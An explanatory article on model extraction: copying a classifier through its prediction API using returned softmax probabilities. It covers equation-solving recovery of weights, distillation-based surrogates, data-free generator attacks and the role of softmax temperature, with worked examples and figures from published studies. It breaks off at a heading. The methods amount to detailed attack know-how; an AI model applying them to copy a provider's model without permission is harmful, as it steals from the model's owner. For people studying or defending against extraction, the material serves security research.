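# Model extraction from output probabilities and the effect of softmax temperature

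## What is model extraction, and what do softmax probabilities reveal?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model using only its answers to queries. A company trains a model and keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) on its own servers. Customers send in queries, such as photographs, sentences or rows of medical measurements, and receive predictions. An attacker does the same, saves each input with its prediction, and trains a second model on the pairs. With enough queries, the second model may behave much like the first, even though the attacker has never seen the weights.

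The original is called the *victim model* and the copy the *surrogate model*, but the terminology varies. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists "oracle", "secret model" and "mentor model" as other names for the victim, and "knockoff", "clone" and "student" for the surrogate.

What an attacker learns from a query depends on whether the provider returns only the most likely class or a probability for every class. Neural networks usually compute these probabilities with a function called softmax, whose temperature parameter controls how evenly it spreads probability across the classes.

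### The setting and the motives

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set out the usual setting for model extraction. The attacker has black-box access, so they see only the model's inputs and outputs, and they may or may not know the model's type or what data it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues found that the commercial services offered at the time by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the predicted class. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list query budget, computing power and time as limits on the attacker, and add that much depends on whether the attacker has data resembling the victim model's training data.

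The most obvious motive for model extraction is to save money. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, building a good model requires collecting samples, labeling them, often with a human expert, and going through many rounds of training and adjustment. Someone training a surrogate still has to find inputs, but the victim model supplies the labels, as Jagielski and Papernot point out in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (2020). Each label requires one query. Tramèr and colleagues reported that Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models whose owners charged for access. At that rate, 100,000 labels would cost $50.

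Other attackers want the copy to help them attack the original. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call this reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. An attacker who has the surrogate's weights can search for inputs that fool it and then try them on the victim, which is a worry if the victim filters spam or malware. The attacker can also probe the surrogate for hints about which records the victim was trained on. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that someone with a stolen copy can retrain it for harmful purposes, outside the provider's access controls and usage limits.

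In the current dispute over language models, the motive for extraction is theft. The usual term in that dispute is *distillation*, which means training one model to match another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation and said the benefits were shorter development and lower training costs.

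How much the practice matters is less clear. In a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, so this is thin evidence either way. Both sides accept that distillation is an ordinary technique, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models. The dispute is over permission, and it mostly concerns generated text, which shows the words a model picked but not their probabilities.

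### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity, depending on what its owner wants from it. *Accuracy* is how often a model's prediction matches the true label. *Fidelity* is how often the surrogate's prediction matches the victim's, whether or not the victim is correct.

Suppose a victim model sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs and gets eight right, mistaking two small dogs for cats. Surrogate A gives the same ten answers, including both mistakes, so its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity is 100%. Surrogate B labels all ten photographs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but its fidelity is only 80% because it disagrees with the victim about the two small dogs. Surrogate C labels the small dogs correctly but mislabels two photographs that the victim got right. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as A's, but its fidelity is only 60% because it disagrees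 with the victim on four photographs.

A thief who wants a working product should prefer B. Someone planning to attack the victim should prefer A, because a weakness in A is more likely to be a weakness in the victim too. Jagielski and colleagues note that these two aims conflict whenever the victim is imperfect. They also note that a high-accuracy surrogate is easier to get, because it need not reproduce the victim's mistakes.

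Comparing fidelity percentages across papers is also risky, because the percentages depend on the inputs tested and papers measure agreement differently. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity as the probability that the two models choose the same top class on inputs from a stated distribution. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement twice, once on ordinary test data and once on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The uniform test can catch disagreements in regions that ordinary data seldom reach. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, notes that a surrogate can match a decision tree on every natural test input and still miss whole branches. Some researchers do not count matching labels. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), for example, uses R², which measures how closely the surrogate's numerical outputs track the victim's.

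### Logits, softmax and the two kinds of label

A classifier with K classes ends in a layer that produces K raw scores, one per class. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be any real numbers. *Softmax* turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. The results are all positive and add up to 1.

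Softmax removes only the overall level of the logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* gives the example of logits (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10), which produce identical probabilities even though the network has treated the two inputs differently. Anyone with the exact probabilities can calculate the difference between any two logits, because ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. The difference between the highest and second-highest logits is the *margin*.

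A *hard label* gives only the top class, *top-k output* gives scores for only the k highest-ranked classes, and a *soft label* gives a probability for every class. The *non-target mass* of a soft label is the total probability of all classes except the top one.

Training moves a model's probabilities q towards a target p by lowering a loss, a number that measures the mismatch. The standard loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*:

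H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

With a hard label the target is 1 for the named class and 0 for the rest, so the sum shrinks to a single term, −ln q for the named class. How the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes makes no difference to the loss. With a soft label every class contributes. Many papers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* instead:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

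The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p, H(p, p). This entropy is constant because the victim's answers do not change while the surrogate trains, so minimising the KL divergence also minimises the cross-entropy. The KL divergence is slightly easier to interpret because it is zero when the surrogate matches the victim exactly.

A soft label can reveal errors in a surrogate that a hard label misses, without an extra query. Suppose a victim model is given a photograph of a car and returns 0.982 for "car", 0.018 for "truck" and 0.0003 for "carrot". One surrogate outputs (0.98, 0.019, 0.001) and another outputs (0.98, 0.001, 0.019), which wrongly ranks carrot above truck. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.020 against the hard label "car", so training on that label favors neither. Against the soft label, the first has a KL divergence of about 0.0003 and the second about 0.05.

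### Where distillation came from

The technique predates most of the research on extraction, and its inventors meant it for models they already owned. Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published it in 2006 as "model compression". According to Ba and Caruana, the method passes unlabelled data through a large, accurate model, often an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are combined), and trains a small network on the resulting scores. Some of the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

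In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its present name and added the temperature. They argued that much of what a network has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, a network may give an image of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still far higher than the probability it gives to a carrot.

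Their experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on hard labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the data used to train the small network, and it still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised its bias towards answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of them, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the size of the correction using test performance. The large network's probabilities on other digits had evidently carried a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like.

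This helps attackers, who can collect the same kind of information from any provider that returns soft labels. *Caliber* (2026), a proposed defence for services that return scores, assumes that training a surrogate takes far fewer queries with full score vectors than with hard labels. The reduction depends on how much of the vector the provider returns.

### Temperature

The *temperature* T is a positive number that divides every logit before softmax:

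pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Ordinary softmax is the case T = 1, and a higher T gives flatter probabilities. The probabilities for the car photograph above came from logits of (8, 4, 0), with a margin of 4. The same logits give quite different probabilities at other temperatures.

| T | Car | Truck | Carrot | Non-target mass | Truck minus carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
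| 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 | 0.155 |
| 16 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 | 0.581 | 0.072 |

The ranking never changes, because dividing a set of numbers by the same positive number does not reorder them. The hard label is therefore "car" in every row, but the temperature changes how visible the lower classes are. At T = 1, a reader who rounds to two decimals sees 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, and cannot tell how much more likely a truck is than a carrot. At T = 4, the gap between truck and carrot is easy to see. Raising the temperature further eventually narrows that gap. By T = 16, all three probabilities are approaching one third, and the gap is less than half of what it was at T = 4.

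Temperature changes how easy the information is to see, but if the probabilities are exact, every row contains the same information. The ratio of car to truck probabilities falls from about 55 at T = 1 to 2.7 at T = 4 and 1.28 at T = 16, but T × ln(p_car/p_truck), the difference between the two logits, is 4 each time. Someone who knows T and has unrounded probabilities can recover this difference from any row.

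### Three temperatures with one name

Papers use "temperature" for three different settings, which different people control. Readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The *served temperature* is the T that a provider applies to the probabilities it returns. At a served temperature of 4, every customer who submits the car photograph receives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the predicted class does not change.

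The attacker chooses the *training temperature*, which is used to soften both the victim's and the surrogate's outputs before comparing them in the loss. This choice also changes the size and direction of each training step. Hinton and colleagues used the same high temperature for both models during training, then set the small model's temperature back to 1. The attacker can do all this without the provider's cooperation. Jagielski and colleagues define distillation at temperature T as training on the victim's probabilities raised to the power 1/T and rescaled to sum to 1, which has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. For the car photograph, the fourth roots of the unrounded T = 1 probabilities are 0.995, 0.366 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum gives the T = 4 row. So even if a surrogate learns best at a training temperature of 4, that doesn't mean a provider reveals more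 by serving at 4.

The *sampling temperature* applies to language models, which write by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time at random from a softmax distribution. If "car", "truck" and "carrot" were the only candidates for the next word, with logits of 8, 4 and 0, the model would write "carrot" about once in 3,000 draws at T = 1, once in 11 at T = 4 and once in four at T = 16. Many services let customers set the temperature, which changes the words they get back but doesn't necessarily show them any probabilities. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates an attacker's control over generation, such as the ability to modify the temperature, from how much information the service returns, such as whether log probabilities come with the text.

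## How does an attacker turn returned probabilities into a copy?

An attacker can use returned probabilities in two ways. If the victim model is simple enough, each answer gives an equation in its unknown weights, and the attacker can collect enough equations to solve for them. Otherwise, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the answers, as in ordinary distillation, to match the victim's behaviour rather than recover its parameters. For small neural networks, the two methods are nearly the same.

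### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a classifier with two classes. It has one weight for each of the d numbers in its input, plus a bias, and it computes the probability of "yes" as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

This is softmax for two classes whose logits differ by w·x + b. Taking the logarithm of the odds recovers that difference:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The right-hand side is linear in the d + 1 unknowns, so each query gives one equation. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that d + 1 queries therefore determine the whole model, as long as the equations are linearly independent.

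Suppose the victim has weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Input | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the bias from the second and third equations gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. If the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the third answer would have confirmed w₁ but left w₂ unknown.

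Suppose the provider serves the model at temperature 2 without disclosing it. The same inputs return 0.562, 0.777 and 0.438, with log-odds of 0.25, 1.25 and −0.25. An attacker who assumes T = 1 gets weights of (1, −0.5) and a bias of 0.25, exactly half the true values. Halving the parameters doesn't change the sign of w·x + b, which determines the predicted class, so the copy predicts the same class as the victim on every input. It also returns the same probabilities as the service, but the attacker doesn't learn the scale of the original parameters.

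Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on various public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The copies' predictions matched those of the original models on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of input features, not on the amount of training data.

A model with more than two classes has more unknown parameters, but each query also returns more probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on a five-class softmax regression and a neural network with 20 hidden units, both trained on US census records.

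| Victim | Unknowns | Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Softmax regression | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" treats the multiclass equations as non-linear and solves them numerically, by minimising a loss. This isn't strictly necessary for softmax regression. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is linear in the input, so 106 suitable queries with exact answers would determine everything about the model that affects its output. This doesn't work for the neural network, because its hidden layer transforms the inputs non-linearly before softmax is applied. The network's loss can also have several local minima,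 and the solver may stop at the wrong one. Extra queries helped, and with five per unknown parameter the copy was almost perfect.

The "equation solver" for the neural network was ordinary gradient descent, run for up to 1,000 passes over the collected answers. An attacker would also use gradient descent to train a surrogate. This experiment differs from attacks on larger networks mainly because the attacker knew the architecture and could make several queries for every parameter.

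### The learning loop

The attacker starts with a pool of inputs, sends some of them to the victim, and stores the returned probabilities, called soft labels. The attacker then chooses an architecture for the surrogate and trains it to match those probabilities. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as minimising KL(victim‖surrogate) over the queries, and notes that attackers typically leave the true labels out of the loss because obtaining them costs money. Some attacks stop after one round, while others use the partly trained surrogate to pick more informative inputs and query again until the budget runs out.

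If the surrogate for the logistic regression above starts with every parameter at zero, it returns 0.5 for any input. With this loss, each training step moves the parameters in proportion to the gaps between the victim's probabilities and the surrogate's, which are initially 0.122 at (0, 0), 0.424 at (1, 0) and −0.122 at (0, 1). The bias affects all three predictions, so with a step size of 1 it moves by the sum of the gaps, 0.424. The first weight moves by 0.424 and the second by −0.122. This step reduces the total KL divergence from 0.49 to 0.23, although the prediction at (0, 1) temporarily gets worse because the bias has moved the wrong way for that input. Further steps converge on weights of (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5, the same answer that the equations gave.

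Jagielski and colleagues tested the loop at a much larger scale. Their victim was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but ignored its labels. A large surrogate trained on the victim's probabilities for a tenth of the photographs had the correct class among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time, slightly more often than the same network trained on ImageNet's human labels (83.5%).

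Much larger gains came from using images that the attacker never sent to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a method that guesses labels for unlabelled data and trains on the guesses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 250 queries produced a surrogate with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 53.4% without MixMatch. With 4,000 queries it reached 93.3%, compared with the victim's 95.8%. These query counts are small, but the attacker in this experiment had the victim's entire training set except for the labels.

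### Why accuracy is easier to copy than fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues argue that learning-based extraction works well for accuracy but badly for very high fidelity, because a high-fidelity surrogate must also reproduce the victim's mistakes. Some of those mistakes come from chance events in the victim's training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

To measure the effect, they repeatedly extracted a classifier of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) with different random choices. The surrogates agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test images. Sharing the victim's starting weights and data order raised agreement only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic. Even with the same random choices, agreement on unusual inputs was much lower, at 73.6% on images altered to fool the victim and 65.7%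 on random noise. This lower agreement matters most to attackers who want the surrogate for reconnaissance, because they care about these inputs.

The experiment shows that chance limits fidelity, but 93.4% isn't a general limit. In the same paper, a surrogate for a classifier of house-number photographs agreed with its victim on 97.6% of test images, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reached 99.96% on their small network by gradient descent. The limit seems to depend on how hard the task is and how precisely the queries determine the surrogate's parameters.

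### Recovering the weights directly

Jagielski and colleagues instead returned to equation solving, this time for networks with one hidden layer. Their method relies on the ReLU, a common hidden unit that outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant until some unit switches on or off, then changes abruptly.

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, f(x) = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5). The attacker queries points along a line through the input space and finds a kink at (−0.25, 0), where the unit switches on or off. Across the kink, the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂, so the first weight must be twice the second in magnitude. Along the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ increase together, the slope changes by 3. It would have changed by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite.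 The attacker then uses further queries to find which side of the kink the unit is active on. After doing this for every hidden unit, the attacker can find the output layer with linear algebra.

An attacker can copy the victim network without recovering its exact weights. Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the hidden units. No set of queries can distinguish between such networks because they all behave identically, so any of them works as a copy.

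Jagielski and colleagues copied MNIST digit classifiers of up to 50,000 parameters with 100% fidelity on the test set. At 100,000 parameters, the copy disagreed with the victim on two of 10,000 images. The attack took between 150,000 and 1.2 million queries and required raw logits at 64-bit precision, which few real services would return. Small numerical errors in the direct recovery could also spread, and in the worst case a recovered network agreed with its victim only 80% of the time. Retraining part of that network on the victim's answers corrected most of these errors, raising agreement to 99.75%.

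Later researchers have treated weight recovery as a branch of cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered a 100,000-parameter network with about three million queries, and the copy's output differed from the victim's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), earlier attacks almost never got past the third layer in practice, because the equations for deeper layers could leave some weights undetermined and attackers could mistake kinks from later layers for kinks in the layer they were working on. Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, but each layer had only eight units, and the attacker still had to know the architecture and have access to unrounded outputs.

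*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combines weight recovery with learning from predicted labels alone. On the two smallest artificial victims, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. On two CIFAR-10 victims, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even though the procedure had privileged access to the victims' internal values and weights. Recovering a whole modern network this way is not yet close to possible, although the last layer of a language model is easier to recover.

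### Which inputs the attacker sends

For larger networks, attackers mostly rely on learning, which depends heavily on the inputs for its success. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked one victim trained on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They used up to 50,000 distinct images from each of several datasets, with random noise as a control. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy on the victim's own task.

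| Inputs sent | CIFAR-10 victim (accuracy 95.5%) | SVHN victim (accuracy 96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% | Not tested |
| SVHN house numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

An attacker could copy a classifier of house numbers almost perfectly using photographs of animals and vehicles, and could come fairly close using only noise. Against the CIFAR-10 classifier, noise produced a copy with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is a simpler task, so a copy can learn it from almost any input.

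Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer's *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs* (2019) had reported similar variation. They sent 600,000 images of random black and white pixels to four small convolutional networks and trained surrogates with nearly the same architecture on the probabilities the networks returned. The surrogate reached 95.9% accuracy on MNIST, against the victim's 99.0%, and 81.2% on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, against the victim's 94.8%. On notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J, it reached only 10.5%, against the victim's 88.6%.

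How evenly the victim spread the noise images across classes doesn't explain why the attack worked on one dataset and failed on the other. It worked on MNIST, where the victim chose "6" for only 198 of the 600,000 images, but failed on notMNIST, where every letter was the top class for at least 3,950 images. The kind of noise also mattered. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, grey levels drawn uniformly at random gave 11.7% accuracy, while patterns in which neighbouring pixels tended to match gave 98.0%. The patterns probably worked better because neighbouring pixels also tend to match in real images.

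An attacker without suitable images can train a second network, called a generator, to produce them. Truong and colleagues train the generator to produce images on which the victim's and surrogate's outputs differ, then train the surrogate to match the victim's outputs on those images. The attacker has no access to the victim's weights, so training the generator requires measuring how the victim's outputs change when an image changes slightly, which uses up queries. The surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy on SVHN after two million queries and 88.1% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million.

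Newer work mostly tries to reduce the number of queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about two million queries, with fewer swings during training than an earlier generator attack. *DiMEx* (2026) addresses the "cold start" problem, in which an untrained generator produces pure noise, so its first queries are largely wasted. Its attack starts instead with a diffusion model, an image generator already trained on pictures.

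Zhu and colleagues replaced the generator with 100,000 public ImageNet photographs, favouring classes whose names resembled those in CIFAR-10. Their surrogate reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.0%. Choosing classes by name added only 0.37 percentage points over choosing photographs at random, so most of the benefit must have come from real photographs and better training, including a high training temperature.

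Zhu and colleagues ran Truong and colleagues' generator attack with 20 million queries and got 40.6% accuracy, less than half the accuracy originally reported. Truong and colleagues had themselves failed to reproduce a rival attack's results. They also warned that success may depend on settings that take extra queries to tune, which their query totals leave out. Comparisons in which researchers rerun a competitor's method therefore deserve some suspicion.

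### Does copying save money?

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat because an attacker often bears much the same costs as the victim. Successful attacks tend to use in-distribution data, meaning inputs like those in the victim's training set. An attacker who already has such data mainly needs labels, and can often buy those elsewhere.

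Paying people to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400. A generator attack with 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, once Google's minimum price, the attack would cost $10,000. An attacker who sends only 3,000 in-distribution images could pay up to $0.80 per query and break even, but using so few images lowers the copy's accuracy. In experiments, querying with a tenth of the victim's training data produced a copy with 79.2% accuracy, and using half produced one with 92.1%, compared with the victim's 95.5%.

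In the same study, surrogates trained on in-distribution images did about equally well with the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels. If that holds generally, an attacker with such images gets nothing from the victim that another labelling service couldn't provide. Out-of-distribution inputs helped attackers who had little in-distribution data, but an attacker with half the training set gained at most 1.4% from them.

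The benefit of outside data depended on the victim giving informative answers to unfamiliar inputs. When Shafran and colleagues modified their victims to return plausible but false probabilities whenever confidence was low, most outside data largely stopped helping.

Zhu and colleagues wrote partly in reply, and their result weakens the argument as it applies to ordinary image classification. Their 100,000 queries would cost $50 at Google's old price, far less than the $2,400 for human labels, and the photographs were already public. But they did not test a victim model that gives false answers to unfamiliar inputs, and CIFAR-10 is a favourable case for the attacker because similar photographs are easy to find.

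The savings in computing can be larger. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes a victim that took 56 hours to train on graphics processors and a surrogate that took about five minutes. The victim was a large pretrained model for networks of linked data. It returned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its inputs, rather than class probabilities, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary classifier.

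Shafran and colleagues accept that extraction can be worthwhile when labels are expensive, as with medical data. A hospital's rival might have plenty of scans but few specialists to read them. The victim model's answers could then replace expert labeling, the most expensive part of the work, although the rival would still have to obtain the scans.

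## What does temperature change when a surrogate is trained?

An attacker who has collected soft labels can try different training temperatures without querying the victim again. The training temperature softens both models' outputs in the loss and determines how much each class contributes to a training step. At a high temperature, the surrogate learns more about how the victim ranks the unlikely classes. This helps if the ranking is informative, but can hurt if it isn't or if the surrogate is too small to learn it.

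### The gradient

Let v be the victim's logits and z the surrogate's, with softened probabilities p = softmax(v/T) and q = softmax(z/T). The loss is the cross-entropy C = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Its gradient is the rate at which C changes as each surrogate logit changes. The logarithm of softmax is

ln qᵢ = zᵢ/T − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Since the pᵢ add up to 1, substituting this into the loss gives

C = −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ/T + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

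A small increase in zᵢ changes the first term at a rate of −pᵢ/T and the second at a rate of qᵢ/T, so

∂C/∂zᵢ = (1/T)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

The KL divergence has the same gradient, because it differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant. Moving a logit against its gradient lowers it if its class has too much probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, using these gradients passed back through the layers to calculate each adjustment.

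In the car photograph example, the victim's logits are (8, 4, 0). A surrogate whose three logits are equal gives each class a probability of one third at any temperature. For this surrogate, the table shows the gap qᵢ − pᵢ for each class, before multiplying by 1/T.

| T | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | −0.648 | 0.315 | 0.333 |
| 4 | −0.332 | 0.089 | 0.243 |
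| 16 | −0.086 | 0.007 | 0.079 |

At T = 1, training pushes "truck" and "carrot" down almost equally, much as it would with the hard label "car". At T = 4, the push on "carrot" is 2.7 times the push on "truck", so the surrogate starts learning that a car looks more like a truck than like a carrot. Raising the learning rate at T = 1 wouldn't have this effect, because it would scale the pushes on all three classes by the same factor.

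A flexible enough surrogate, trained for long enough on exact probabilities, would reach the same solution at every temperature. The gradient is zero only when q equals p, and at any positive T that requires the surrogate's logits to equal the victim's up to a constant. Temperature matters in practice because training stops early and surrogates rarely match their victims exactly.

### Why losses include a factor of T²

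At high temperatures the gaps shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T, and the gradient contains another factor of 1/T, so the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². In the example, the gradient for "car" is −0.648 at T = 1, −0.083 at T = 4 and −0.005 at T = 16.

Hinton and colleagues compensated by multiplying the soft-label loss by T². They combined this loss with a second one, calculated on the true labels at T = 1, and without the factor the soft labels would have had almost no influence at a higher temperature. With the factor, the gradient for "car" becomes −0.648, −1.328 and −1.374 at the same three temperatures.

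An attacker who has no true labels trains only on the soft-label loss, so multiplying that loss by T² affects only the size of the training steps. How much this matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so leaving out T² at T = 100 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 10,000. AdamW, another common optimiser, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which largely cancels any constant factor. Two surrogates trained on the same soft labels at the same temperature can therefore learn at very different speeds, depending on the optimiser and whether the loss includes T².

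### Very high and very low temperatures

When T is much larger than the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and softmax becomes almost linear. With K classes and an average surrogate logit of z̄,

qᵢ ≈ 1/K + (zᵢ − z̄)/(KT)

The same approximation holds for p. Subtracting one from the other and including the T² factor gives

T² × ∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (1/K)[(zᵢ − z̄) − (vᵢ − v̄)]

This is the gradient of a squared error between centred logits, meaning logits with their average subtracted. At a high enough temperature, distillation therefore trains the surrogate to match the victim's centred logits, with every class counting equally. Hinton and colleagues derived this result for logits that already average zero. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) derives it without that assumption.

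The centred victim logits for the car photograph are (4, 0, −4), so the scaled gradients for the untrained surrogate approach −1.333, 0 and 1.333 as the temperature rises. The gradient for "truck" approaches 0 because the surrogate's centred logit for that class already matches the victim's. At T = 16 the values are −1.374, 0.109 and 1.265, so raising the temperature further would change them little.

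Kim and colleagues found that a surrogate's average logit drifted during training at high temperatures, and they recommended training on the squared error between raw logits instead. *Exploring the Connection between Knowledge Distillation and Logits Matching* (2021) proves that high-temperature training and logit matching become equivalent if both models' logits start with the same mean, because the gradients on the logits always average zero. The drift doesn't affect the surrogate's probabilities, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

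As T approaches 0, softmax puts all the probability on the top class. If the two models disagree, the gap is −1 for the victim's top class, 1 for the surrogate's and 0 for every other class. If they agree, every gap is zero and the surrogate learns nothing from that input. Kim and colleagues call this label matching. It differs slightly from ordinary training on hard labels, which holds the surrogate's temperature at 1 and so keeps raising its confidence after it predicts the right class.

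### Softening probabilities without the logits

The formulas above use the victim's logits, but most services return probabilities. An attacker can still apply any training temperature. The logarithm of a returned probability is

ln pᵢ = vᵢ − L, where L = ln Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

L is the same for every class. Dividing by T gives vᵢ/T − L/T, and softmax ignores a constant that is subtracted from every class, so

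softmax(ln p / T) = softmax(v/T)

Because exp(ln p / T) equals p^(1/T), the fourth roots of the car photograph's probabilities, once rescaled to sum to 1, matched its probabilities at T = 4. The identity requires full precision, because a small probability that the provider has rounded to zero has no logarithm. If the provider already applies a temperature other than 1, the resulting temperature is the product of the two.

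Zhu and colleagues present this identity as the first demonstration that temperature scaling works in black-box extraction. They write that researchers had considered it impossible because softmax has no inverse. The logits can be recovered only up to the constant L, but L doesn't affect the temperature-scaled probabilities.

Earlier attacks had used the same idea. Jagielski and colleagues trained on p^(1/T), which is the same formula. When they copied the classifier trained on Instagram images, they used T = 1.5, which they chose by random search.

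Truong and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10 when they compared different sets of query images. For their generator attack, they estimated the logits by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting the average of those logarithms. On one victim model, the average error was about 0.00001, compared with 4.98 for the unadjusted logarithms. The error was so small because the victim's true logits averaged almost exactly zero.

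Truong and colleagues needed this correction because their loss compared logits directly, without softmax to remove the constant. With the correction, they reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.2% using unadjusted logarithms and 76.7% using the KL divergence. Matching logits resembles distillation at a very high temperature, so this result is weak evidence in favor of high temperatures. However, the loss also trained the generator, and Truong and colleagues attribute the KL divergence's poor result to gradients that became too small to train the generator well. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the loss's effect on the surrogate.

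What Zhu and colleagues add is an explicit proof and evidence from much higher temperatures.

### Extraction at a temperature of 100

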